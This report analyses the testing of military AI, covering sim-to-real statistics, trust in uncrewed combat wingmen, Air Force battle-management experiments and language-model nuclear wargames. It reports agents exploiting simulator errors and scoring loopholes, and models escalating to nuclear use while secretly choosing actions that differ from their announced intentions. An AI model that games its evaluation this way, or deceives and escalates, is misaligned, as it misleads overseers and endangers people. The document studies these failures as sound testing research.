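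GAO supports part of this programme. In December 2025, it recommended that test policies allow for repeated rounds of testing, continuing user input, and digital twins, which are models that engineers keep up to date with data from a real system. The Defense Department agreed fully with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly with five.

The objections to the strategy are mostly about its pace. The memo calls for new commercial AI models to be in service within 30 days of their public release, while the F-35's newer aircraft model will have taken more than two years from first installation to accreditation. The comparison is a little unfair, because a program that drafts plans is easier to replace than a model of a fighter. But a crew's experience with last month's software may not apply to this month's, and a simulated partner has to change whenever the real one does. Faster simulation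 helps only if validation speeds up too, and the strategy was issued while the office best placed to judge validation was understaffed.

### What a million clean runs can show

Suppose a machine completes *n* independent tasks without a failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The upper 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

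limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is close to 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is large.

| Clean record | Upper 95% limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 live flights | 13.9% |
| 64 simulator missions with human pilots | 4.6% |
| 1,000,000 automated simulated runs | 0.0003%, or 3 in a million |

The middle row uses the number of F-35 missions only for scale, because their results are classified. People flew those missions in a simulator in real time, so producing a million of them would require a constructive simulation.

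The first row puts only a weak limit on how often the real machine fails. The last row's limit is some 46,000 times lower, but it covers only the simulated machine in simulated situations. To apply it to the real machine, a tester has to assume that the simulator contains every situation that matters and represents each one correctly.

Now suppose the simulator is perfect in 98% of real situations, and the other 2% lie outside its scope. They might involve a new kind of decoy, for example. The machine fails in 30% of them. Its real failure rate is

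0.98 × (failure rate inside the scope) + 0.02 × 0.30.

The second term alone is 0.6%, or 6,000 in a million. That is 2,000 times the simulated limit.

| Simulated runs, all clean | Limit inside the simulator's scope | Limit on the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.89% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.6003% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000003% | 0.6000% |

The first thousand runs are useful, but after the first million, another 999 million improve the answer by only 0.0003 percentage points. More runs can't repair the gap because each one draws on the situations that the programmers put in. If the decoy isn't one of them, it won't appear in any run. Information about it has to come from outside the simulation, through intelligence, a live trial or combat.

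An enemy could also raise the share of these situations from 2% to 20%. They alone would then add 6 percentage points to the failure rate, and the simulated record would still look perfect.

A crew that hears "no failures in a million runs" will expect none in the next 1,000 missions, but at a failure rate of 0.6% there would be about six. These failures would all come from unfamiliar situations, so the crew would have had no practice in recognising them.

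### What live trials should sample

Live flights are scarce, so it matters which missions testers choose. Twenty flights drawn at random from ordinary conditions have only an 11% chance of revealing any failure of this kind, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 500. In the situations that the simulator leaves out, where the machine fails 30% of the time, nine flights have a 96% chance of revealing a failure.

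Testers should therefore list what the simulator omits or represents crudely, and test those things first in live flights. The F-35 tests applied a similar principle in reverse, using the simulator for missions that the ranges couldn't stage. Live flights supplied real weapons, real weather and the data for validation. A threat missing from both the simulator and the live flights would still have gone untested.

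Some live trials should also repeat conditions the simulator covers, with its prediction recorded beforehand. Otherwise nobody will know whether the 98% is as accurate as it looks. The most informative conditions to repeat are those where an error would change a decision. For a learned agent, these include the conditions it steers toward most often in simulation, because it may have learned to exploit a simulator error there.

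A list of threats can't include those its writers haven't thought of. To cover them, testers can give an opposing team real equipment and let it choose its own tactics, without telling the crew what to expect. The Defense Science Board's request for unbriefed surprises for Patriot crews was similar.

Testers can also estimate how often situations fall outside the simulator's scope. Suppose they log 200 situations from ordinary exercises and find four that it couldn't have reproduced. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such situations is roughly 0.5% to 5%. If the machine fails in 30% of them, they add about 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points to its failure rate. That range is wide, but giving it to a crew is far more honest than telling them 3 in a million. The estimate comes from peacetime exercises, though, and an enemy could push the rate up.

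A crew that watches the machine fail three times in nine flights chosen to test its weak spots might conclude that it fails a third of the time everywhere and stop using it. The crew needs to be told that the machine fails in about a third of these situations, and that these situations make up about 2% of the total. If the crew has trained in the simulator, testers can also ask before each live trial how many failures they expect, and record when they rely on the machine. With those few extra questions, the same flights would measure both the machine's sim-to-real gap and how well the crew's trust carries over from the simulator.

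## Fighter pilots and uncrewed wingmen: learning in the simulator first

The US Air Force plans to have 500 combat-ready uncrewed wingmen by 2032 and eventually 1,000, ExecutiveGov reports. These jets, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), have no cockpit and fly alongside crewed fighters, whose pilots direct them. Most of those pilots will probably first work with one in a simulator, so this may be the largest current attempt to build trust in a military machine before it is used in war.

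Two designs are in production, General Atomics' FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's FQ-44 Fury (prototypes have an extra Y, as in YFQ-44A). The Air Force ordered both in June 2026, four months before an F-22 pilot first directed one in flight. Whatever it knew in June about how fighter pilots work with these aircraft must have come largely from simulators, stand-in drones and operators on the ground.

### What the pilot orders and what the software decides

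In the October 2026 flight, the F-22 pilot sent broad tactical instructions to a single YFQ-44A instead of steering it, and the drone's software worked out how to follow them. In an earlier test with an MQ-20 Avenger, a General Atomics drone that stood in for a CCA, the pilot told the drone to perform tactical manoeuvres, change its waypoints, fly a combat air patrol and carry out simulated attacks, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). Defense One's *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (2025) describes a similar flight in October 2025, in which the pilot gave the orders on a tablet.

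An order such as "patrol here" doesn't specify the height, the speed, the direction of each turn or the distance from other aircraft. Something other than the pilot has to choose these, because the pilot is too busy.

The U.S. Air Force states in its July 2026 announcement, *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*, that only a human operator can decide to release a weapon. An uncrewed wingman that can't receive orders by radio therefore can't fire unless a human has already approved the attack.

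### What a pilot has to learn

Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, argued in 2022 that the success of uncrewed wingmen in combat would depend mainly on how well they team with people, and less on their weapons and sensors. Losey (2022) summarises her advice in *Air Force must build trust to add drone wingmen, report says*. She wanted operators to be involved from early in the design, and pilots to be able to depend on the drones and still control them in a fast, chaotic battle.

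To do that, a pilot needs to know how the wingman usually behaves. If it always turns left at the end of each patrol leg, she can plan around the turn without looking. She also needs to know its limits, such as how many targets it can track before it starts to confuse them.

Failures are harder to learn. A wingman that loses its link might continue with its last order, circle, or fly home. Any of these could be sensible, but a pilot who expects it to fly home may be surprised to find it still ahead of her. She may not even know that the link has failed, because a wingman that has been shot down also goes silent. A failed sensor can be worse. If a wingman's radar stops detecting aircraft and doesn't report a fault, the pilot's display looks the same as it would if there were no enemy.

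The Air Force's announcements about its 2026 flights describe orders that the aircraft carried out, but not what the aircraft does when a link or a sensor fails. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the simulators teach that behavior correctly.

### Practice on the ground

The Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, works out how to use the new aircraft. It began as a detachment in 2023 and later became the equivalent of a squadron, according to AVweb's *U.S. Air Force Activates Experimental Operations Unit*. Task & Purpose reported that the unit would start with simulations and move on to flights based on them. It uses two simulation centres at Nellis, where it also studies what DVIDS, the US military's media service, calls "non-materiel considerations", presumably matters such as tactics and training rather than equipment.

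The Navy, which has its own CCA programme, has similarly had F-35 pilots use touch-screen tablets to control several simulated wingmen against simulated threats. They did this in the Joint Simulation Environment, the simulator the Pentagon had accredited for the F-35's own tests. In an announcement reproduced in Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics*, the Navy claims that pilots can fly more sorties there in a week than on open-air ranges in a year. The announcement includes no figures for how often the simulated wingmen failed or misunderstood an order.

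The Air Force's unit also flew daily sorties with a YFQ-44A at Edwards Air Force Base in California from 5 to 12 April 2026, giving the aircraft tasks in flight (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Air Force's Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*). Its commander, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, stressed that each sortie had "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" at the controls (U.S. Air Force, *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*). That makes the sorties useful for studying trust, because a test pilot's job is to look for faults, and how test pilots rely on a machine is a poor guide to how squadron pilots will.

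### Kendall's case for simulation

Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary who has flown in the X-62A, argued for simulation at a Mitchell Institute discussion in July 2026. People "have to accumulate a basis for trust over time", he said, according to Military Times. He considers simulators with human pilots the best tool for learning to use uncrewed wingmen, because pilots can complete many more trials in a simulator. The pilots fight a simulated battle together, with threats and friendly aircraft shown on their displays.

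He is right about the number of trials, and the Navy's comparison of a week with a year illustrates the difference. Having many trials matters most when a partner's behaviour depends on the situation, because the pilot needs to see how it behaves in many situations. But the trials only help if the simulated wingman behaves like the real one.

At the same event, Kendall also suggested using intensive simulation to check whether operators' interventions are necessary (Military Times, *‘Let the AI do it’*, 2026). This is hard to do in the air, because if a pilot cancels her wingman's attack on a real flight, no one finds out what would have happened otherwise. In a simulator, researchers can return to the moment before she cancelled it and run the battle 1,000 times with her intervention and 1,000 times without. If the attack hits a decoy in 700 of the runs without her intervention, she was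 probably right to step in. Repeating this for many interventions would show whether a pilot steps in at the right times, which the disengagement counts in DARPA's dogfighting programme could not show.

Instructors judge a pilot's decisions by what happens in the simulator, which is dangerous if the simulated wingman behaves differently from the real one. Suppose she cancels attacks near a coastline because she suspects that the wingman confuses fishing boats with warships there. If the real software makes that mistake but the simulated wingman doesn't, all her interventions will look unnecessary, and a conscientious instructor will train her out of the habit. The Patriot crews learned to trust their system in much the same way, from scenarios that gave them too little reason to doubt it.

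### What supports the combat claim

Kendall also said that in the simulations, crews with CCAs were soundly beating crews without them and "not losing any manned fighters". In the remarks Military Times reported, he didn't give the number of battles, describe the enemy, or say how reliable the simulated links and software were. It is unclear whether the Air Force has published any results behind the claim.

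The claim could easily be true. According to Kendall, the first batch of CCAs are weapons carriers, so a force with them has more missiles and gives the enemy more aircraft to shoot at, and it would be surprising if that made no difference. A fairer test would give the force without CCAs something of equal cost, such as extra fighters or longer-range missiles.

Simulated results also depend on the assumed enemy. Kendall's wording suggests the losing side had no uncrewed wingmen, but at the same event he said China is working on them and air battles could soon pit CCAs against CCAs. He called it a "hard game" to understand Chinese systems, tactics and vulnerabilities, and a simulated enemy can only be as accurate as that understanding.

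The assumption about the links between pilot and wingmen may matter most, since a human has to authorise every shot. A simulator can get the links' average reliability right and still mislead pilots. In an invented example, a pilot directs four wingmen, and each is out of contact on 5% of missions in both of two simulators. The links fail independently in the first simulator, while an enemy jammer cuts off all four at once in the second.

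| | Links fail independently | Jammer cuts all four at once |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of wingmen in contact | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Missions with no wingman in contact | 1 in 160,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Missions with fewer than two in contact | About 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 20 |

A pilot who trains in the first simulator will almost certainly never be left alone there. She could reasonably adopt tactics that need at least two wingmen, because those tactics would work nearly every time in training. Against the jammer, they would fail on one mission in 20, and she would have had no practice at fighting her way out alone.

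The results also depend on the software that flies the simulated wingman. If programmers write a simple stand-in that always does what the pilot meant, the results describe the aircraft the Air Force hopes to have. They can still be a good reason to buy the aircraft, but they don't give a pilot good reason to expect her real wingman to behave the same way.

Kendall also recalled asking a crew developing CCA tactics why there wasn't more resistance to CCAs. A young fighter pilot answered that the aircraft were "going to save our lives". The pilot may be right, but the answer shows that expectations can be high before most of the force has flown with one.

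### The live flights of 2026

The programme has moved quickly in the air as well. In the table, the last column lists what the live events simulated or replaced.

| Date | What flew | Simulated or replaced |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | An F-22 pilot directed one drone over Nevada | An MQ-20 stood in for the wingman |
| July 2026 | A YFQ-44A launched an AIM-120 air-to-air missile | The missile was inert |
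| July 2026 | YFQ-44As operated with crewed aircraft from Creech Air Force Base, Nevada | The combat scenarios |
| October 2026 | An F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A | The combat tasks |

In November, several CCAs using Shield AI's Hivemind software flew in formation and practised tactics for air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

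These events are good evidence that the aircraft can fly, carry weapons and respond to orders from a fighter. General Dale White, who oversees the programme, said in the U.S. Air Force announcement that the missile firing also allowed his team to check digital models against "actual data". That comparison can help show whether the aircraft performs as it did in simulation, at least when releasing a missile.

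None of these demonstrations measured trust, as far as the published accounts show. A demonstration shows only that something can happen. If the F-22 pilot in October had expected the YFQ-44A to carry out every order correctly, and had failed to notice that it got two wrong, the flight would still have been a successful demonstration.

The Air Force released little about that flight. Stassis (2026), *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, and The Vanguard USA's *F-22 pilot directs Anduril's YFQ-44A CCA in flight test* both cover it, and the latter notes that the Air Force didn't give the exact date or location or name the software supplier. The Air Force said it would use the data for software integration, further testing and its ideas about how to use the aircraft. These are legitimate purposes, and the Air Force could also have measured trust on the same flight.

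The exercise at Creech was mostly about logistics. According to Military Embedded Systems' *Semi-autonomous combat aircraft tested in U.S. Air Force distributed operations exercise* (2026), the Experimental Operations Unit assessed how to service, refuel, arm and relaunch the aircraft. The Air Force's operational test centre was there to collect data, and its commander, Brigadier General Jesse Friedel, said exercises like this could inform fielding decisions "well ahead of the normal process" (MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*). So the people who would need to measure reliance in live flights already attend them.

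### How many wingmen one pilot can watch

The Air Force wants each pilot to direct several uncrewed wingmen, which is much harder than directing one. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that officials and companies have suggested three to eight per crewed fighter, and that the current plan is unclear. It also reports that Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition official, warned at a simulation and training conference on 1 December 2026 that a "massive cognitive load" already overwhelms operators. He said that connecting all the new sensors risks drowning them in data. He wants a system more like a phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use.

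Rough arithmetic shows why this affects trust as well as comfort. Suppose each wingman does something once a minute that the pilot should check, and each check takes ten seconds.

| Wingmen | Seconds of checking needed per minute |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 3 | 30 |
| 8 | 80 |

A pilot with eight wingmen could check only three-quarters of their actions, even if she did no flying and spent all her time checking. She would have to leave the rest unchecked, and a computer logging her behaviour would record a great deal of reliance she couldn't avoid. The October flight couldn't have exposed this problem because it had only one wingman.

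A simulator can test whether more wingmen would overload a pilot, because adding seven simulated ones costs almost nothing. Cropsey also favours making "all of the trials and the errors in the virtual space" before risking lives, and overloading a pilot is a good example of such an error. His description of the virtual world as a seamless extension of the real one is less convincing. The F-35 simulator took eight years to reach accreditation, and even then it had limitations.

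### Testing trust measures in an F-16 simulator

If pilots are to learn about their wingmen in simulators, someone has to measure what they learn. Scielzo and Lin (2025), in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, tried several measures at once. Both work for CAE, which provides military training and paid for the study.

Of the 28 participants, 14 were military pilots with an average of about 1,600 flight hours, and 14 had little or no flying experience. Each sat in an F-16 simulator and used a tablet to direct four simulated CCAs against enemy air defences. Every mission had five possible targets, some real and some decoys. The tablet combined the wingmen's sensor data into a confidence score for each target, and participants were told to treat a score above 80% as a recommendation to attack. They could check the score by looking at each wingman's data separately.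 After they attacked or dismissed a target, they received a report on whether they had been right.

Everyone flew four missions of up to 15 minutes each. The experimenters controlled whether the scores were accurate.

| Mission | The five recommendations, in order | Hostile boats to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three bad, two good | Yes |
| 2 | All good | Yes |
| 3 | Three good, two bad | No |
| 4 | All bad | No |

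Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on the tablet as often as they liked, and the rating box blinked if they left it untouched for 45 seconds. Scielzo and Lin gave more weight to ratings made soon after a report. Weighted this way, trust averaged 3.82 in missions 2 and 3, and 2.37 in missions 1 and 4 (F(1, 84) = 69.53, p < .01). Participants also followed the recommendations more often, and identified targets more accurately, when the recommendations were good or started well.

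So trust and reliance both moved in the right direction. Scielzo and Lin add that early accuracy anchored people's trust, which then changed little when accuracy changed. That is plausible, but mission 3 both started better than mission 1 and had more good recommendations overall, three against two. Separating the two explanations would have required missions with the same number of good recommendations in a different order. The paper also describes the missions inconsistently. The sequences above come from its results, but its design table lists mission 3 as bad throughout and mission 4 as two good recommendations followed by three bad. The table is probably the mistake, since otherwise people gave high trust to wingmen that were always wrong.

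Trust did not differ significantly between mission 2, where every recommendation was right, and mission 3, where three in five were. It also did not differ significantly between mission 4, where none were right, and mission 1, where two were. The sample is small, so the study may have missed real differences. But if the pattern held up, people would be sorting wingmen into good and bad without much sense of how good or how bad. A pilot needs to judge a wingman's reliability more precisely than that to decide whether to check a target.

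The evidence linking trust to performance was mixed. The tablet ratings had no significant relationship with accuracy or compliance, contrary to the claim in the paper's discussion that they were related to performance. A longer questionnaire after each mission did correlate with accuracy (r = .41) and compliance (r = .48). But these correlations pool missions with good and bad recommendations, and good recommendations would raise trust, compliance and accuracy together. The correlations therefore don't show that trusting the wingmen more makes a pilot perform better, and more trust should make her perform worse when the recommendations are bad.

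The biometric results are weaker still. Participants wore a wrist sensor, but the researchers lost much of the data because of procedural errors and the simulator's metal shell, and had heart readings only from the pilots. They compared heart rates within 30 seconds of a report with heart rates at other times, relative to each pilot's own average. The difference was significant (p < .01) but tiny, at −0.03 against −0.01 on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviations of about 0.28, or roughly 0.07 of a standard deviation. If the readings follow a bell curve, a reading taken near a report would be lower than one taken at another time about 52% of the time, so a computer could tell them apart barely better than chance.

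Even a large difference would have been hard to interpret, because the pilot also learned from the report whether the attack had succeeded. A pilot's heart can react to news that the wrong target was hit without any change in trust. Scielzo and Lin call the relationship preliminary and acknowledge that clear inferences are difficult to draw.

The study also showed little effect of workload, perhaps because the hostile boats didn't make the missions hard enough. In mission 1, people who reported more workload followed fewer recommendations and identified fewer targets correctly, but the researchers found no such pattern in the other missions. The study is therefore a weak test of Cropsey's warning.

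The simplest instrument for measuring trust in CCAs, a box on a tablet the pilot is already using, worked best. The pilot's responses can be compared minute by minute with the wingman's record. The study did not test whether this measure is valid in a real aircraft, since it had no live flights and CAE programmed the wingmen's behaviour itself.

### When an update changes the wingman

A pilot who has learned how her wingman behaves may have to relearn it after a software update. To make updates easy, the Air Force has designed a common software architecture that lets it move programs between aircraft and replace one supplier's with another's. Instapundit's blog post *SKYNET SMILES* quotes Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who manages the Air Force's fighter programmes, as saying that this lets it send out "the best algorithms" rapidly, whoever wrote them. Good reasons for this approach include competition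 between suppliers and faster repair of known faults.

Better software can make a pilot and an uncrewed wingman perform worse together for a while. In a hypothetical example, a wingman does 50 tasks over land and 50 over sea. With the old software, it makes most of its mistakes over sea, so an experienced pilot checks all of its work there and none of its work over land.

| Mistakes in 100 tasks | Old version | New version |
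|---|---|---|
| Over land (50 tasks) | 2 | 5 |
| Over sea (50 tasks) | 8 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 6 |
| Over land, where the pilot doesn't check | 2 | 5 |

The update removes four of every ten mistakes, but the number that get past the pilot rises from two to five. She is not at fault, but she is relying on her thorough knowledge of the old version.

Experience with the old software also slows the pilot's relearning, as it did for the Marine in the earlier example who had watched a flawless simulated robot. If she has watched the old version do 50 tasks over land and gives every task equal weight, she needs to watch the new version do 100 before the failure rate she expects rises from 4% to 8%, still short of the true 10%. If she has watched 500 in a simulator, she needs 1,000. Kendall is right to value a large number of trials, but after a software change they delay her adjustment unless someone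 tells her how far to discount what she has learned.

A useful way to prepare pilots for a software update would be to run the old and new versions through the same few thousand simulated situations, find those where they behave differently, and have pilots fly a selection. Before each one, the pilot would predict what the wingman will do. A release note with the new average failure rate would be less useful, because it would show that the average had improved but not what the wingman now does differently. Most updates might need only an hour of this training. Replacing one supplier's software with another's could need a new course, because the wingman would do so many things differently. The simulators would also need the new version before the squadrons get it.

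In a mixed formation, a pilot might direct two wingmen running one company's software and two running another's, and would need separate expectations for each type. A drone-control experiment by de Visser and colleagues suggests this will be hard, since one drone known to be faulty also lowered people's trust in the flawless ones.

### After the simulator

Kendall wants the aircraft to go on to Red Flag, the Air Force's leading large air-combat exercise, held at Nellis. He expects this to be "fascinating", but fears that the service will use early setbacks as an excuse to "retreat", Military Times reports. His concern is reasonable, because new weapons often do badly at first. But a setback in an exercise also gives pilots their safest chance to correct what the simulator taught them. The Air Force could avoid both overreacting to setbacks and ignoring them by writing down in advance which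 failures would mean changing the aircraft, which would mean changing the simulator, and which it would accept.

*USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s first went to a different exercise, Emerald Flag, flying about 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida in early December 2026. Emerald Flag usually focuses on the networks that connect aircraft and commanders, so it could test the links central to Kendall's claim. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, the Experimental Operations Unit's director of operations, had said in September that the unit's contribution would be small. But he thought people get "intangibles like trust in the CCA" from such live "building blocks", and that the lessons would be as valuable as learning whether the radio works.

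Bartlett's and Kendall's views are compatible, because a pilot can learn the controls and see hundreds of situations in a simulator, then find out in the air whether the simulator was accurate. But finding out whether trust carried over requires comparing how pilots rely on the wingmen in each setting. According to AVweb, the unit's announced plan includes live flights "to verify simulation results", which could mean checking only that the aircraft and the tactics perform as predicted. The published descriptions don't mention comparing pilots' reliance, though the unit may intend to do so without having announced it.

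The comparison would not need many flights. Suppose six pilots fly the same mission in the simulator and then in the air, giving 30 orders each time. The tablets that already receive the orders could also record how often a pilot checks on a wingman afterwards. Luck alone would make all six pilots check more often in the air, or all six check less often, only one time in 32. The researchers would also have to count the wingman's mistakes in both settings.

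## AI advice in simulated battles and wargames

Armed forces want software that helps commanders decide which orders to give, as well as uncrewed wingmen that carry orders out. The advisory software is harder to test because nobody can fight the same battle twice with two different plans. Testers use a simulated battle instead, and they often judge the advice by the simulation's own standard of a good decision. A mistake in the simulation can then make poor advice look excellent.

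### The DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of short experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Each tested software on a different part of battle management, the job of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight.

DASH 2 took place that summer in downtown Las Vegas. BABL AI's *Air Force Experiment Shows AI Can Boost Speed and Accuracy* describes a two-week exercise for military operators, companies and Air Force programmers. The task was to "match effectors", or choose the best available weapon for each target. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without it. Two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour,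 and the U.S. Air Force considered them about as accurate as people.

In DASH 3, that September, the software had to produce courses of action, which are plans that combine several kinds of forces and account for risk, fuel, timing and routes. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that the software took under a minute, and that 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid. People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard.

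The software was clearly much faster. The Air Force puts the gain at up to 90%. Going from 19 minutes to one would save about 95%, so the figures may come from different comparisons.

A good way to choose among options matters more than the number of options. With 6,000 solutions to 20 problems, a commander would have 300 for each problem. Reading those 300 at 30 seconds each would take her two and a half hours, so something has to pick out a few for her.

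When a program produces 300 solutions to each of 20 problems, the 6,000 solutions are not independent tests of its accuracy, because a program that misunderstands a problem may get all 300 solutions to it wrong. Suppose it gets every solution right on 14 problems and every solution wrong on the other six. Its accuracy is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 48% to 85% based on the 20 problems. Treating the solutions as independent would give an interval of 69% to 71%.

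According to the Air Force, a single change to an algorithm in one DASH 2 case would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. This suggests that most of the failures had one cause. But a change chosen to fix known failures will look good on those failures, so developers would need to test it on new problems to confirm the improvement.

### Who decides whether a plan is viable

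The software was about as accurate as people in DASH 2 and twice as good in DASH 3. It may have improved between the two, but the comparison also changed.

Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) reports that the DASH 3 result came from the best of several tools. Selecting the top scorer tends to overstate its true success rate. If five tools each had a true success rate of 90%, and testers judged 30 plans from each, the best of the five would score about 96% on average through luck alone. This effect is too small to explain a gap of 49 percentage points, but a fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team.

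Breaking Defense also describes the scenario as one that Air Force training doesn't typically cover, so the people were working outside their experience, while the developers may have built their tools for this kind of problem. The comparison is still useful because wars involve unfamiliar problems, but 48% is probably a poor estimate of how well the same people would plan a mission they had trained for.

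The DASH 3 result depends heavily on who judged the plans' viability and by what standard, and both are unclear. Experienced officers who didn't know which plans came from software would provide a strong test. A program that checks each plan against a list of constraints would be quicker and more consistent, but it would favour the software, since developers can build the same list into their tools.

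Suppose a plan has to pass five independent checks, such as having enough fuel and arriving on time. A person who passes each check 86% of the time will produce a valid plan about 48% of the time. Software would have to pass each check 99.4% of the time to produce valid plans 97% of the time. On these assumptions, the failed human plans might be mostly good ideas with one arithmetic error. The software's advantage would still matter, because a force can't carry out a plan that leaves it without fuel. But a simple program that checked people's arithmetic could remove most of the gap, so the result would be little evidence that the software had better tactical judgement.

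Official descriptions of these experiments vary in tone. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts one speaker's measured analysis of the work with a press release in which Colonel Jonathan Zall said DASH 2 "proved human-machine teaming is no longer theoretical". According to the U.S. Department of War, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Finney, who commands the squadron that hosted DASH 2, praised the experiment's "operational fidelity". Realistic screens and time pressure would justify that description, but they wouldn't show that the scoring matched what works in battle.

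Scoring affects which plans a battle manager learns to trust. If she works with the best tool for two weeks and hears that 97 of its 100 plans were viable, she will reasonably expect that rate to continue. But to rely on the tool appropriately, she also has to spot the three that weren't. People whose own plans fail half the time may not be good at this, although checking a plan is usually easier than making one. If the scoring missed some bad plans, she has learned to accept plans like those too.

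### How a winning plan can exploit the scenario

Suppose a scenario lasts 60 minutes and awards a point for every target destroyed. One plan fires 20 of the force's 40 missiles and destroys eight of ten targets. Another fires all 40 and destroys all ten. The second plan wins only because the scenario ends before the enemy's next attack, when the force would have no missiles left. A human planner might keep some missiles back out of habit and score lower. Software that searches for the highest score has no reason to keep any back unless its developers build one in. Dogfighting agents similarly exploited errors in a simulator's physics.

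The more plans the software searches, the less trustworthy the winner's score becomes, even when the scoring has no obvious loophole. In an invented example, the software generates plans and recommends the one with the highest score. The plans' true merit has a standard deviation of 10 points, and the scenario's scoring adds a random error with the same standard deviation.

| Plans generated | Winner's average score, compared with a typical plan | Winner's average true merit, compared with a typical plan |
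|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | +22 | +11 |
| 300 | +41 | +20 |

The best of 300 plans is better than the best of ten, but its score overstates its merit by about 20 points instead of 11, because the search selects for scores that are too high by chance as well as for good plans. A commander who trusts the score will therefore be more overconfident with the more powerful tool. The overstatement could be larger in practice, since a loophole in the simulation favours the same kind of plan every time, and a longer search is more likely to find it.

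One precaution is to score the recommended plan again in a different scenario, written by other people with different rules. If the plan still does well, it probably doesn't depend on a quirk of the first scenario. As with the F-35 simulator, a scenario approved for one use, such as timing software, isn't automatically approved for grading plans.

### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have had language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play the leaders of countries in a crisis. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), models of the time, such as Anthropic's Claude 2, played against one another in wargames between invented nations. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some entered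 arms races, and a few games ended in nuclear use. The escalations were sudden and followed no reliable pattern.

In the same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, without nuclear options. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes a milder finding from the original, that models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario. Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because developers have replaced the models several times.

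Payne's own simulation is more elaborate. Three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players first assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announced intention. Payne numbered the 30 available actions from −95 for complete surrender, through 450 for a first nuclear strike on a military target, to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw the descriptions but not the numbers.

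At least one side used nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games (95%). All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice through a rule that represented accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. The same rule could turn a nuclear threat into a nuclear strike, the next step up. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing.

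Deadlines seemed to greatly change how GPT-5.2 played. In games without a deadline, it used nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost all four of its games against other models. In games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another, and that safety tests should vary the time pressure.

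That advice is sound, but the experiment doesn't isolate the deadline. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. The instructions for one of these scenarios included "success requires decisive nuclear action", and those for another included "all options must be considered". The opponents differed as well. Three of GPT-5.2's four games without a deadline were against Claude, which won all its no-deadline games against other models. Five of GPT-5.2's eight games with a deadline were against Gemini. There is some evidence that the deadline mattered anyway, because GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in a deadline scenario about mineral rights whose instructions did not mention them. Running each scenario with and without the deadline would show whether it did.

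### What Payne's rules reward

The scoring also helps explain why nuclear use was so common. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that chose the more extreme action, roughly in proportion to the gap between the two numbers. A side that gains enough territory wins outright.

Suppose the opponent fights an all-out conventional war, which scores 100 points. A player who does the same gains nothing. Offering a ceasefire scores −15, which puts the player 115 points behind and loses them territory. Launching a nuclear strike scores 450, which puts the player 350 points ahead. Nuclear fighting wears down both sides' forces, but the game has no separate penalty for civilian deaths.

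Another rule makes the first nuclear strike especially valuable. Until someone has used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy the enemy's cities counts as only 350 when territory is calculated, instead of its full 850. Against the same conventional opponent, the threat therefore creates a gap of 250 before the first strike and 750 after it. Payne introduced this rule to separate threats from use, and to give weight only to threats from leaders in a war that has already gone nuclear. But it also gives a player a reason to use a nuclear weapon first, so that its later threats count in full.

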